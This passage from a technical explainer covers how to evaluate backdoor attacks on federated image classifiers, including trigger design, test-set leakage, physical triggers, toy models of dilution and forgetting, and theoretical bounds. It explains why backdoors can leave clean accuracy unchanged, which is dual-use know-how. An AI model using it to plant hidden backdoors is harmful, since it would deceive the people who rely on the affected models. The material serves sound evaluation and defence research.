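The assembled trigger should also be the same size as the patterns it is compared with. A larger pattern is probably easier for a model to detect, so a split trigger with more pixels would have an advantage unrelated to the splitting. Dao and colleagues therefore gave all their patterns the same number of pixels, adjusted for each dataset: 4 by 4 for the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, 5 by 5 for CIFAR-10 and 10 by 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. The trigger therefore covers 2.0–2.4% of the image in all three datasets. With the sizes matched, they found DBA less effective than an ordinary fixed pattern, contrary to the original DBA paper, though they attribute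 this mainly to differences in when the server selects the hostile clients.

### Adding the trigger before preprocessing

An attacker can change what a camera sees or what an image file contains, but normally can't change the numbers inside the model's software, so the tester should add the trigger before the software processes the image. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks add it afterwards, typically after normalisation.

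Normalisation puts pixel values on a scale that suits the network. An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to values between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the average for that colour and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $v$ is the rescaled value, $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z$ is the number the network receives. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, give $\mu = 0.4914$ and $\sigma = 0.2471$ for the red values in CIFAR-10. The brightest red ($v = 1$) becomes 2.06, and no red ($v = 0$) becomes −1.99.

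Suppose a tester wants to add a white square but writes the value 1 into the image after normalisation. For red, this corresponds to an original value of 0.4914 + 0.2471 = 0.74, and the other two colours are similar, so the square is light grey. If the tester writes 3 instead, the original red value is 1.23, which is brighter than white and can't occur in an image file.

The grey square is a fairly harmless mistake. If the attacker trained with the same square, the experiment measures a backdoor with a grey trigger. The impossible square is more serious, because a model can probably learn an unnaturally strong signal easily, and the resulting ASR would describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

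Dao and colleagues found a possible case of this in the official code for A3FL, an attack that computes its trigger to suit the model. The code restricted triggered images to values between −2 and 2. They write that this range is impossible because normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and that the attack became significantly less effective when they corrected the error.

Whether the original range was impossible depends on what "normalised" means. If the software only rescales pixels to values between 0 and 1, Dao and colleagues are right. But with the CIFAR-10 constants above, real images have values from −1.99 to 2.06 in red, −1.98 to 2.13 in green and −1.71 to 2.12 in blue, so limits of −2 and 2 would be almost correct. The drop in effectiveness doesn't settle the question, since a narrower range restricts the attacker and would weaken almost any computed trigger, but it does show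 that a published ASR can depend heavily on one line of code.

Resizing can cause similar problems. If the software shrinks a large photograph to 32 pixels square, a small sticker in it will blur or disappear, while a pattern added after the shrinking stays sharp. A simple precaution is to save each triggered image as an ordinary image file, load it again and pass it through the unmodified software. This forces every pixel into the range real images can have.

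An attacker who computes the trigger may keep changing it during training. In that case, the tester should report which version the test used.

### Keeping training images out of the test

Dao and colleagues also report that Neurotoxin's evaluation used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor. This is a problem because a model may memorise that certain photographs should be labelled as birds without learning anything about the trigger, and it will then score well on those photographs and badly on new ones.

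How much this inflates the ASR probably depends on the attack. If thousands of different images carry the same square in the same corner, the model will most likely learn the square, because it is the only thing the images have in common. The ASR on new images may then be almost as high. The risk is much greater if the attacker has only a few dozen images, as with green cars, because the model could memorise them.

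The triggered test images need to be made from different photographs than the triggered training images. Herath and colleagues did this in their experiments with sunglasses, using different original portraits for the two sets. If the same portrait had appeared in both, the model might have recognised the face instead of the sunglasses.

Their hostile clients also trained on pairs of images, one with the sunglasses and one without, and their test set was separate. Under plain averaging, they report an ASR of 81.3% with one network and 91.7% with another. A second experiment used stop signs with a small blue hat above them, which the attacker wanted classified as a different traffic sign, and the ASR was 100%. Only stop signs received the hat, so this is a one-to-one backdoor, and the result does not show whether the hat would work on other signs.

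### Semantic backdoors and the green-car experiment

Testing a semantic backdoor requires photographs that already contain the trigger. These can be scarce, and the attacker needs some of them for training.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used three features of car photographs in CIFAR-10 as triggers, each for a separate backdoor. Only 63 photographs were suitable: 30 of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a striped wall.

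For each backdoor, they set aside three of the photographs for testing and gave the attacker the remaining 27 green cars, 18 cars with stripes and 9 cars in front of the wall. Each hostile client also had 640 ordinary images, the same number as an honest client.

To get a larger test set, they made 1,000 versions of the three held-out photographs by rotating and cropping them at random. The backdoor accuracy was the share of these 1,000 images that the global model labelled "bird". They do not need to remove the target class, because every image in the set shows a car. (The 1,000 images come from only three photographs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 different photographs would be.)

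On this test set, the single-round attack described earlier reached almost 100% backdoor accuracy, which then gradually declined. The attack had no effect on the main task. The experiment covered five rounds before the attack and 95 after it.

In testing, the backdoor worked on rotated and cropped images of three cars that the attacker had not trained on. This doesn't establish how general the backdoor is, because the test did not measure what share of all green cars the model would mistake for birds.

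The striped wall made a more effective and longer-lasting trigger than the green cars, although the attacker had only a third as many photographs of it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars resemble the honest clients' data more closely, so honest training is more likely to overwrite the backdoor. They did not test this explanation directly, but they report that a backdoor disappears from the global model faster if honest clients have images with similar features.

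This measure of attack success counts only the images that the model labels "bird". When it fell in later rounds, the model had presumably gone back to labelling the cars as automobiles, but it could also have started labelling them as trucks. Robust accuracy, here the share of the 1,000 images that the model labels "automobile", would distinguish the two.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues do not report false positives, which they consider poorly defined for this kind of backdoor because the model also correctly labels images of actual birds as birds. This is a good reason not to count every "bird" answer as a false alarm, but a tester can still count how often the model labels ordinary cars as birds, which is never correct. If a backdoor for green cars also works on red ones, the attacker has less control over the model than the 100% success rate suggests.

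### Edge-case images

*Attack of the Tails*, the paper by Wang and colleagues, studies backdoors whose triggers are unusual kinds of image. A model would normally classify these images correctly, but they are rare enough that they are unlikely to appear in either the training data or the test data. The paper calls them edge cases. In formal terms, a set of images is a $p$-edge-case set if every image $x$ in it satisfies

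$$P_X(x) \leq p$$

where $P_X(x)$ is the probability of the image under the distribution of ordinary data and $p$ is a small number greater than zero. The paper excludes images with a probability of exactly zero, because it is easier to detect inputs that do not belong to the distribution at all.

For CIFAR-10, the edge cases were photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, and the target label was "truck". The dataset contains airplanes, but none from Southwest. The researchers downloaded 245 photographs and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. They put 196 in the training set and 49 in the test set, then added copies of every photograph rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This gave 784 training images and 196 test images.

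They were right to divide the photographs before rotating them. Otherwise, most of the test photographs would also have appeared in the training set at a different angle, and the model could have memorised them.

Their other two image experiments used the following test sets:

- **Handwritten digits.** The edge cases were sevens from ARDIS, a collection of digits from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the target label was "1". The attacker trained on 66 of the sevens. The paper describes the test data as the 1,000 images of the ARDIS test set. To measure this backdoor, the set should contain only sevens.
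- **ImageNet.** The edge cases were photographs of people in traditional Cretan costumes. The researchers picked a target label at random from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They report 67 photographs for training and 33 for testing, or 268 and 132 with rotated copies. They had downloaded 167 photographs, so these numbers leave 67 unexplained.

For the digits, the researchers also checked that their edge cases were unusual. They fitted a statistical model to the features that a trained classifier computes from each image, and used it to estimate how probable each image was. The estimated probabilities were much lower for the ARDIS digits than for the ordinary MNIST digits. Without such a check, whether a photograph counts as an edge case is a matter of judgement.

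A tester can't find such a backdoor with a standard test set, because the set contains no Southwest planes. The tester also can't compare the same photograph with and without the trigger, since the trigger is the kind of plane rather than something added to it. The most useful comparison is with photographs of other planes. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole clean test set, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 airplanes, the share of Southwest planes labelled "truck", and the share of Southwest planes labelled "airplane", which is the robust accuracy.

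The experiment tested a defence that adds random noise to the global model. The noise reduced the backdoor's success, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. With more noise, accuracy on the Southwest planes fell by more than accuracy on the others. The model classified fewer of them as trucks, but it did not go back to recognising them as airplanes. As with model B in the table above, the ASR alone would have made the defence look better than it was.

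The results also depend on who has the unusual images during training. In most of the paper's experiments, only the attacker had them. When honest clients also had some, with the correct labels, the backdoor became less effective, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of the images. In reality, some honest clients would probably have such pictures, because both airlines and passengers photograph the planes. An ASR measured when only the attacker has the images is therefore probably higher than it would be in practice, and the same is true of the green cars.

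### Physical triggers

A physical trigger is an object that someone can wear, hold or attach to something. The most direct way to test it is to photograph it. Wenger and colleagues did this for face recognition, again without federated learning. Their seven triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They photographed ten volunteers with and without each object, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds, and collected 535 ordinary photographs and 2,670 with a trigger.

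They trained on 80% of the ordinary photographs and kept the rest to measure clean accuracy. They then added enough photographs with one of the triggers to reach the share of poisoned training data they wanted. The leftover photographs with that trigger became the triggered test set.

Under this arrangement, using more photographs for poisoning leaves fewer for testing. If Wenger and colleagues took about the same number of photographs with each object, they had around 380 per trigger. Poisoning 25% of the training data would use about 140 of these and leave 240. Poisoning 40% would use about 285 and leave fewer than 100. A pixel pattern avoids this problem because the tester can add it to as many images as necessary.

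With 25% of the training data poisoned, the results for one of their networks, VGG16, were:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 98% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% |
| Bandana | 100% | 98% |
| Earrings | 92% | 69% |

The earrings did badly because of their position rather than their appearance. The models gave most weight to the middle of the face. When the researchers edited the photographs to move other triggers off the face, the ASR fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. A test set in which everyone wears the object in the usual place might therefore overestimate how well the attack would work on people who had pushed their sunglasses up into their hair.

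The leftover photographs show the same ten people as the training photographs, which is reasonable for face recognition because the model is only supposed to recognise those ten. But they also show the same objects, so we can't tell from the results whether a different pair of sunglasses would set off the backdoor. This matters if the aim is to estimate how often people would set it off by accident.

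Real cameras add blur, noise and compression. Wenger and colleagues added these to the test photographs after the trigger was in the picture, without changing the trained models. The backdoors mostly kept working. The ASR for the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, stayed high even when the poorer image quality had noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, the ASR fell along with clean accuracy.

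Taking thousands of photographs is expensive, and Wenger and colleagues provide some evidence that testing on edited images gives similar results. They trained models on photographs to which they had digitally added sunglasses or a bandana, then tested them on both edited photographs and photographs of people wearing these objects. The attack success rates were high and similar on both.

This gives some support to the approach of Herath and colleagues, whose triggered test images were all edited, but it covers only two objects, both large and in the middle of the face. Herath and colleagues also discarded edits with obvious flaws, such as distorted faces, so their test images may show the trigger more clearly than an ordinary snapshot would. A tester would still need some real photographs to check that edited ones give a realistic ASR for small objects or objects near the edge of the picture.

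## Why the same model passes one test and fails the other

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training images. A hostile client's loss has two parts. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write it in essentially this form:

$$L = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \ell(T(x), y^{*})$$

where

- $D$ is a set of ordinary images with their true labels,
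- $B$ is the set of images to which the attacker adds the trigger,
- $\ell$ is the model's loss on one image with one label, and
- $T(x)$ and $y^{*}$ are, as before, the triggered image and the target label.

Clean accuracy measures how well the model has learned to classify clean images, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures how well it has learned to assign the attacker's label to images that carry the trigger. These tasks involve different inputs, so the model's loss can be small on both at once.

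Without the trigger, the model could not fit both the clean and the poisoned images well. Suppose an attacker adds a second copy of an ordinary car photograph to the training data and labels it "bird". The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label. The model gives identical images the same probabilities, and those for "automobile" and "bird" can't add up to more than one. The total loss on the two copies is therefore lowest when each label gets a probability of 0.5, which gives $2 \ln 2 = 1.39$. If the second copy carries the trigger, the model can give "automobile" a probability of 0.99 for the clean copy and "bird" a probability of 0.99 for the other, which reduces the total loss to 0.02.

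The hostile client has to train on both ordinary and triggered images. If it trained only on triggered cars labelled "bird", the model could reduce its loss by answering "bird" to everything. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore mix ordinary and triggered images in every batch, the small group of images used for one training step. Answering "bird" every time then gives a high loss on the ordinary cars, and the trigger is the only consistent difference between the cars labelled "automobile" and the cars labelled "bird".

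### A classifier with two features

A toy classifier shows how this works. It calculates a score for each image,

$$\text{score} = a \cdot s + b \cdot t$$

and answers "bird" if the score is positive and "car" if it is negative. The feature $s$ describes the object in the picture and is −2 for cars and +2 for birds. The feature $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$, the four kinds of image get these scores:

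| Image | $s$ | $t$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2 | 0 | −2 | Car |
| Bird | 2 | 0 | 2 | Bird |
| Car with trigger | −2 | 1 | $b - 2$ | Bird if $b$ is above 2 |
| Bird with trigger | 2 | 1 | $b + 2$ | Bird |

The last row assumes that $b$ is not negative. Clean images have $t = 0$, so their scores do not depend on $b$. When $b$ is 3, the model classifies every clean image correctly and every triggered car as a bird, so its clean accuracy and its ASR are both 100%. A clean test set of any size would give the same result for $b = 0$ and $b = 3$.

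The toy example also shows why the training data needs ordinary images. Suppose the score includes a constant $c$ that is the same for every image. If every car in the training data carries the trigger, raising $c$ by 3 fits the data as well as raising $b$ by 3, but raising $c$ also makes the model classify ordinary cars as birds. Including ordinary cars in the training data rules this out.

In this toy example, the ASR jumps from 0 to 100% because all cars have the same $s$, but real cars vary. If $s$ were normally distributed with a mean of −2 for cars and +2 for birds, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, clean accuracy would be 97.7% whatever the value of $b$. The ASR would be 2% at $b = 0$, 16% at $b = 1$, 50% at $b = 2$ and 84% at $b = 3$.

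### Dilution by averaging

A hostile client can set its own $b$ to any value, but the server then averages it with the others. Suppose each round has ten clients with equal weights. One hostile client returns $b = 5$ every time. The other nine have no images with the trigger, so their training does not affect $b$ and they return the value they received. The new global value is

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,b + 0.1 \times 5$$

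Starting from zero, the results are:

| Round | Global $b$ | Score of a triggered car | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | −1.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.36 | −0.64 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.72 | −0.28 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The attack success rate (ASR) stays at zero for four rounds while the backdoor builds up, so an attack can already have changed the model when the ASR is zero. The clean test does not reveal the backdoor in any round.

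If the hostile client took part only in the first round, $b$ would stay at 0.5 and the trigger would never work. This is consistent with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round experiment, in which plain data poisoning failed. According to them, it failed because averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution. An update ten times as large would have raised $b$ to 5 immediately.

The server's learning rate also affects how quickly $b$ grows. If the server moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average, $b$ takes 51 rounds to pass 2 instead of five. Dao and colleagues observed the same pattern with a fixed-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10, where a higher server learning rate made the attack take effect faster.

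### Forgetting

So far, nothing in the toy reduces $b$. This changes if some honest clients have images with the same feature and the correct label, such as green cars labelled "car". A positive $b$ makes the score of these images too high, so training on them pushes $b$ down.

Suppose each of these clients returns half the value of $b$ that it received, while the hostile client still returns 5 every round. The outcome depends on how many of the nine honest clients have such images:

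| Honest clients with correctly labelled green cars | Value that $b$ approaches | First round in which the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | Never |

With three such clients, $b$ approaches 2 but never passes it. The attack fails even though the attacker takes part in every round.

Now suppose $b$ has reached 5, the attacker leaves, and three of the ten clients in each round have correctly labelled green cars. Each round multiplies $b$ by 0.85, so it falls to 4.25, 3.61, 3.07, 2.61, 2.22 and then 1.89. The ASR is 100% for the first five rounds and zero from the sixth onward. This loss of the backdoor through honest training is called forgetting. Clean accuracy does not change during it.

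A server that moved only a tenth of the way towards the average would need 61 rounds to make the same change. Dao and colleagues likewise found that the server learning rate that made the attack take hold more slowly also made the backdoor last longer after the attack ended.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe their attack as two-task learning. The model learns the main task in every normal round but learns the backdoor only in rounds that include the attacker. They compare the fading of the backdoor to "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose one skill when they train on another. The toy example also fits their report that a backdoor fades faster when honest clients have similar images.

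### Where deep networks differ from the toy

In the toy model, a backdoor lasts forever if no honest client has an image with the trigger. In deep networks, the backdoor can fade after the attacker stops, even though no honest client has photographs with the attacker's square in the corner. Dao and colleagues suggest that the network has memorised a link between one specific pattern and the target class, and that this link weakens as training on normal images strengthens the links between natural features and their true labels.

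Fenaux and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one of which planted a simple pattern backdoor. The server then trained the global model further on 2,000 clean images, and the backdoor disappeared. In the toy model, this further training would have no effect on the backdoor, because clean images have $t = 0$ and training on them can't change $b$.

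The main reason for the difference is probably that features in a deep network overlap. The parameters that detect the trigger also help to classify ordinary images. Suppose 1% of the ordinary cars in the toy are hard to recognise and look slightly like the trigger, with $s = -0.5$ and $t = 0.2$. Their score is $-0.5 + 0.2b$, so the classifier gets them wrong once $b$ exceeds 2.5.

At $b = 2.05$, the backdoor works and clean accuracy is still 100%. At $b = 5$, the classifier labels the hard cars as birds, and clean accuracy falls by half a percentage point if half of the test images are cars. Honest clients that have images of these cars will also lower $b$, even though only the attacker has seen the trigger. Overlap can therefore explain both a backdoor's side effects and its gradual disappearance.

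Some real models are closer to the toy model. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model, 94% of the weights are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data, so honest clients rarely change the weights linked to a rare trigger sentence. The model's backdoor accuracy did not show the early drop that the researchers saw in their image models. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes an attack called Neurotoxin that uses the same effect by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely update.

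The image models also differed from the toy in that backdoor accuracy fell after the single-round attack and then rose again without further help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produced a backdoored model close to the global one but surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest training first moved the global model away from the attacker's solution, then often led it to another that contained the backdoor. This can happen because the loss of a deep network has many separate low points, whereas $b$ in the toy can only move up or down.

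### An early test with correctly labelled images

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the images that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. They used the handwritten digits from EMNIST, with about 100 digits from each of 3,383 people. Each person was a client, so the data were naturally non-IID. The server selected 30 clients per round to train a small five-layer network.

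The attacker wanted the model to read sevens from certain writers as ones. It did not matter how the model read other people's sevens, so the trigger was a style of handwriting rather than a pattern added to the image. Because each person writes a seven differently, the researchers counted each chosen writer as a separate backdoor task, and they varied the number of tasks.

Thirty writers contributed about 300 sevens, or 0.09% of all the digits, so misreading every one of them would barely change clean accuracy.

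Sun and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30 and 50 writers, and the attack became harder as the number grew. They say this is because a network of fixed size has to learn more exceptions without losing accuracy on the main task, and because honest clients have more correct examples with which to repair the model.

The experiment does not separate these explanations, but a rough calculation suggests that the second could be important. If the chosen writers take part as honest clients, at least one of them will appear in about 9% of rounds with 10 writers, 23% with 30 and 36% with 50. The model would therefore get corrections about four times as often with 50 writers as with 10.

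They also varied the share of hostile clients. At 3.3%, one attacker took part in every round on average, and at 0.33%, one took part every ten rounds. The attack worked less well when the share fell below 1%, as one would expect if honest clients undo part of the damage between the attacker's appearances. Attackers that appeared at fixed intervals were only slightly more effective than those that appeared at random.

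The paper concluded that an attacker needs many clients for reasonable success, and that limiting the size of each update greatly reduces the success of known attacks. Later attacks have weakened both conclusions. Qin and colleagues' attack, discussed above, usually succeeded with a single hostile client. When Dao and colleagues limited update size on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients hostile, two attacks that compute their triggers still succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. These attacks used different kinds of trigger, so they don't contradict the finding that correctly labelled examples make a backdoor harder to plant.

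### Spare capacity

Sun and colleagues left open how a network's size affects backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) gave a theoretical answer for a single model trained in one place. They asked whether the model has room to learn an extra rule on top of the correct one.

Let $h^{*}$ be the rule that gives every input its true label. A type of model can memorise $k$ extra sets of inputs, $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, if for every choice of labels $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ there is a version $\hat{h}$ of the model such that

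$$\hat{h}(x) = z_i \ \text{for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[\hat{h}(x) = h^{*}(x)] = 1$$

The probability is taken over ordinary data, so the extra sets must be disjoint and practically never occur in that data. The memorisation capacity is the largest possible $k$.

Manoj and Blum proved that a successful backdoor exists if the capacity for sets of triggered images is at least one, and that none exists if it is zero. If the capacity is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at the same time.

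The toy classifier's inputs have two features, but ordinary images all lie on the line $t = 0$. More generally, if inputs have $d$ features and ordinary data occupy only $s$ dimensions of that space (this $s$ is not the toy's feature), a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$ for triggers that shift the input by a fixed amount. For the toy, this bound is $2 - 1 = 1$, which leaves room for one backdoor.

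The capacity can also be zero. If the clean images in the toy included every combination of $s$ and $t$ in some region around zero, any change to the line separating cars from birds would change the answer for some ordinary images. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. A more flexible model can still have spare capacity when data fill the whole space. If it can switch between the two labels more often than the task requires, every two extra switches leave room for another backdoor.

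The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so with enough clean data, the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set. This is one way a backdoor can work without noticeably changing average accuracy.

The theory makes several assumptions:

- There are only two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of the data.
- The model is able to classify all ordinary data perfectly.
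- Adding the trigger does not change an image's true label.
- Training finds a version of the model with the fewest possible errors on the training data.

The last assumption leaves out averaging, forgetting and the way deep networks train. A federated model might have the capacity for a backdoor that averaging prevents it from learning. The definition of success is also strict, because the model must be able to fit every clean and poisoned training example. A capacity of zero therefore does not rule out a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which most attackers would accept.

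### Statistical conditions on the trigger

Spare capacity shows whether a backdoor can exist, but not how strong the trigger must be or how many poisoned images the attacker needs. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies these questions for data poisoning with two classes. In its model, the attacker shifts a share $\rho$ of the training inputs by the same amount, $\eta$, and gives them all the target label.

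They measure the average error in the model's predicted probabilities, which they call its risk. When the loss is the absolute difference between two probabilities, their upper limits become

$$R_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{1 - \rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{\rho}$$

where

- $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{trig}}$ are the risks on clean and triggered inputs,
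- $R_{\text{mix}}$ is the risk on data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as the training set, and
- $h$ measures how much ordinary data vary in the direction of the trigger. It is the share of a class that lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average in that direction, taken for whichever class has more.

Suppose $R_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.5% and $h$ is 0.1%. If 5% of the training data are poisoned, the risk is at most 0.63% on clean inputs and 12% on triggered ones. If only 1% are poisoned, the limits are 0.61% and 60%. Clean inputs make up nearly all of the mixture, so a model that does well on the mixture must do well on them. It could still do badly on the few triggered inputs, so too little poisoning leaves the backdoor unreliable. Too much poisoning damages clean performance.

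The best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. If they don't vary at all in some direction, as with $t$ in the toy example, even a tiny trigger can succeed. Wang, Kundu and colleagues suggest that this explains why triggers that people can't see can work, because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

These results require that inputs within each class become less common with distance from the class average. The limits above also require a trigger that is long enough relative to the distance between the two classes, unless it is perpendicular to the line between them. The theory treats $\rho$ as fixed, and the paper leaves open when an attack can succeed as $\rho$ approaches zero. Manoj and Blum show that it can in some settings, under stronger assumptions about the model and the data.

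A more recent analysis gives exact formulas for a very small model. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied a single artificial neuron trained on two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker adds the trigger to a share $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, then for small $\pi$

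$$\mathrm{CA} \approx \Phi(S), \qquad \mathrm{ASR} \approx \Phi(-S) + \frac{\pi\,\varphi(S)}{4S}\Big[(A^4 + 2A^2)(2S^2 + 1) + 4(S^2 + 1)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is half the distance between the class averages and $A$ is the length of the trigger, both in units of the ordinary spread of the data. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. The ASR rises in proportion to $\pi$, while any change in clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$ or smaller. With $S = 1.5$ and $A = 3$, poisoning 1% of the class raises the ASR from 6.7% to about 19%, and clean accuracy stays at about 93.3%.

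The neuron is so sensitive to the trigger because it can respond to the square of a feature. The weight on the squared feature is zero without poisoning, but under poisoning, training makes it negative, and the neuron then detects the trigger. For a trigger with $A = 5$, the squared feature averages 1 on clean inputs and 26 on triggered ones, so a small weight has a large effect when the trigger is present and a small one otherwise.

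Clean accuracy changes so little partly because the attack slightly lowers accuracy on one class and raises it by the same amount on the other. Accuracy by class should therefore change in proportion to $\pi$, although the average does not. In this model, a tester with enough clean images could detect a difference in per-class accuracy that doesn't show in overall accuracy.

The formulas apply to centralised training with unlimited data, and they fix in advance which feature the neuron learns to square. They also predict that the attack success rate can't reach 100%, however strong the trigger. For $S = 1.5$ and little poisoning, the predicted maximum is 98.5%.

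### How far the theories cover federated training

None of these three theories includes the averaging of client updates. Fenaux and colleagues deal with federated training more directly. They classify a backdoor by $\delta$, the distance between the average update that honest clients would send and the one that hostile clients would send. A backdoor with a small $\delta$ changes the model only slightly, so a little training on clean data can remove it. A larger change takes more training steps to undo, which increases the risk of reducing clean accuracy.

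These claims rest on informal arguments and experiments rather than full proofs. They fit a toy model with overlapping features, where honest training slowly reduces $b$, but not the original toy model, where clean data can never remove the backdoor.

*HPE* (2026) studies federated self-supervised learning, in which clients train on unlabeled images. It proves that if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate low points), the average gap between the model's loss on the main task and the best possible loss shrinks to zero over time, even under attack. In that case, a backdoor need not do any lasting damage to the main task. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and the rise and fall of the backdoor in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image models shows that this lack of convexity can matter.

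*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) reaches a less reassuring result for vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different information about the same examples, such as different parts of an image. The paper calculates an upper limit on how far training remains from a point where it would settle. Under attack, this limit includes a constant that more training does not remove, which the paper interprets as damage to the main task. But an upper limit allows for such damage without proving that it occurs.

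### When the two tasks conflict

Experiments also show that the two tasks can interfere with each other. Outside federated learning, Wang, Kundu and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with square patches of different brightness. On CIFAR-10, a patch with a pixel value of 30 (out of 255) gave a clean accuracy of 93% and an ASR of 99%. Lowering the value to 15 reduced clean accuracy to 90% and ASR to 87%. On MNIST, both were 99% at a value of 30, but a very faint patch with a value of 3 gave a clean accuracy of 89% and an ASR of 91%.

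Models poisoned with a faint trigger did worse on both tests. Their theory predicts this because a faintly triggered image is hard to distinguish from a clean one. In the extreme case, the two images are identical, and the model is trained to give the same image two different labels, as it would be with a mislabelled copy of a photograph.

Learning the backdoor can also conflict with the main task when the model can't learn a new feature. *Let's Focus* (2024) studied federated transfer learning, in which clients start from a trained network and freeze its feature-extraction layers. If these layers do not respond to the trigger, they produce the same features for a triggered stop sign as for an ordinary one. Training on the triggered sign with its wrong label then changes how the model classifies ordinary stop signs. The paper reports that conventional backdoor attacks reduced main-task accuracy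 in this setting.

The toy model behaves the same way if it has no feature $t$. The attacker can then make it classify triggered cars as birds only by changing $a$ or adding a constant to every score, and either change affects ordinary images.

In ordinary federated training, the new features a network learns may still depend heavily on those for the main task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that most existing triggers tie the backdoor closely to the main task, so honest updates that improve the main task also weaken the backdoor. On this view, a backdoor that the model learns separately can escape detection on clean images and last longer than one that interferes with the main task.

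## Controls and sample size

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not prove that poisoning caused it, because some patterns also mislead unpoisoned models. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana on it, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed the sticker's pattern to produce that label, without altering the classifier or its training data.

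If a federated experiment used such a sticker as its trigger, the ASR would be high from the start. A tester who looked only at the final model would attribute all of it to the hostile clients.

### The four cells

To find out how much of the ASR is due to poisoning, the tester also runs the triggered images through the unpoisoned twin. Together with the two clean accuracies, this gives four measurements:

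| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned twin | Clean accuracy without the attack | ASR without poisoning |
| Poisoned model | Clean accuracy after the attack | ASR after poisoning |

The difference between the rows in the first column is the drop in clean accuracy discussed earlier. In the second column it is the excess ASR:

$$E = \mathrm{ASR}(G) - \mathrm{ASR}(G^{\text{twin}})$$

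where $G$ is the poisoned global model, $G^{\text{twin}}$ is its twin, and both are tested on the same triggered images.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, report results for models with and without a backdoor on both clean and triggered images, though not for federated learning. They searched public collections for photographs that happened to contain two objects, and used one of the objects, such as a chair or a pair of jeans, as the trigger. Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 79% and gave the target label to 0% of the triggered images. For poisoned models the figures were 72% and 68%. Poisoning therefore raised the rate of target labels on triggered images by 68 points and lowered clean accuracy by seven. The triggers were ordinary objects, not patterns designed to mislead a classifier, so the ASR alone would have given the right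 answer here.

Testing the unattacked model on triggered images matters much more when the attacker computes the trigger. *SABRE-FL* (2025) studies clients that jointly train the prompt of a vision-language model, and its attacker learns a trigger that moves images towards the target class. Its main table of attack results covers the unattacked model on clean images and the attacked model on both kinds of image. It has no column for the unattacked model on triggered images, so the table can't show how much the trigger would have achieved without the hostile clients.

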